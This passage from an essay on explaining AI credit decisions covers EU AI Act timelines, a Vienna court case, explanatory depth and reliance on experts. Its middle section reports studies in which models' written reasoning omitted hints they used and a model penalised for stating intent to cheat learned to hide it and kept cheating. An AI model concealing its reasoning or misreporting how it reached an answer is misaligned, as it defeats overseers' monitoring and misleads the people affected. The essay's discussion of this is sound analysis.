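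Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus regulation has postponed it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, doesn't postpone, so it applies from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates. It is therefore unclear whether Ana could use Article 86 before December 2027, and for now the judgment is a firmer basis. Even after December 2027, the Act mostly won't apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly.

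### Easy to follow and false

CK's case also shows the opposite danger. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that what the firm had told her was untrue. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had relied on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding applies to accounts like this. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips, locks and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how each one worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films. A manager who reads that the network "weighs income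 against debts" will probably feel that she knows how it works, until someone asks how it treats a self-employed applicant who earns nothing in January. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability to produce more than "just-so stories" that give an illusion of understanding.

Language models make such stories easy to produce, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. If Ana's bank used one, she would get a paragraph of reasons in plain English. But Claude misdescribed how it had added two numbers, and a model can also reason in steps it never writes down. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and found that when a model used a hint, its written reasoning more often than not didn't mention it. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the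 intention and often went on cheating.

Written reasoning can still alert an overseer to a problem. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, the overseer should stop it. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down the steps, more of its reasoning is visible to check. But finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

A false reason may be worse for Ana than none. If the model writes that her debts are too high, she may spend a year paying them off and then be refused again. The bank could have tested that reason by running her application again without the debts. If the answer was still no, the debts weren't the reason, or weren't the only one. Nobody needs to understand the model to run this test. The judgment's two requirements therefore need different tests, since only a person like Ana can show that an explanation is intelligible to her,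 while a machine can help show whether it is true.

### Answering for a decision, and relying on experts

Somebody also has to answer for Ana's refusal. A bank can do this in one sense without understanding the decision, by paying compensation, but answering for a decision usually also means justifying it to the people it affects. The manager can't explain the network's decision, but she can explain why the bank relies on the network, including what the bank checked, how often the network is wrong and why the bank considered that error rate acceptable. "The checker approved it" isn't a justification on its own, because it leaves out what the checker approved.

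Someone might accept all this and still feel that Ana has lost something. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worried that algorithms could make good decisions that still lacked legitimacy, because the people subject to those decisions could neither follow the procedure nor take part in it. If banks, hospitals and ministries all ran on knowledge that no human understood, people might be well looked after but have no standing to object.

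The usual reply is that people already rely on reasons they don't understand. Ana doesn't understand her doctor's reasons for a prescription or an engineer's reasons for trusting a bridge. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often more rational to rely on experts than to think for oneself, and that experts also rely on other experts. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson, for example, relied on one another's expertise.

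This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people should act only on what they understand themselves. But somebody understood each part of the physicists' work, and another physicist could check that part and say publicly that it was wrong. Ana can't judge a dispute between doctors on its merits, but she can see that they disagree, ask each of them follow-up questions and notice who avoids answering. If no human could understand an explanation, only machines could argue over whether it was correct. If those machines had all learned from similar data in similar ways, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who trained separately.

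People can also become experts through study, but no amount of study would let anyone understand the bank's network as the machines did. Ana's daughter could become a doctor, and patients have sometimes learned enough about their own disease to argue with researchers. Even people who never try belong to the group that experts come from.

The comparison does hold in some cases, though. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked, and still don't fully know. Patients didn't lose their standing, because they knew what the drug was for, could refuse it and could tell whether they had woken up during the operation. Nobody had to understand how the drug worked, since they all understood what it did and had their own reasons to care about that. Ana's position is worse, because she knows the bank refused her but can't tell whether it would have treated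 someone else the same way.
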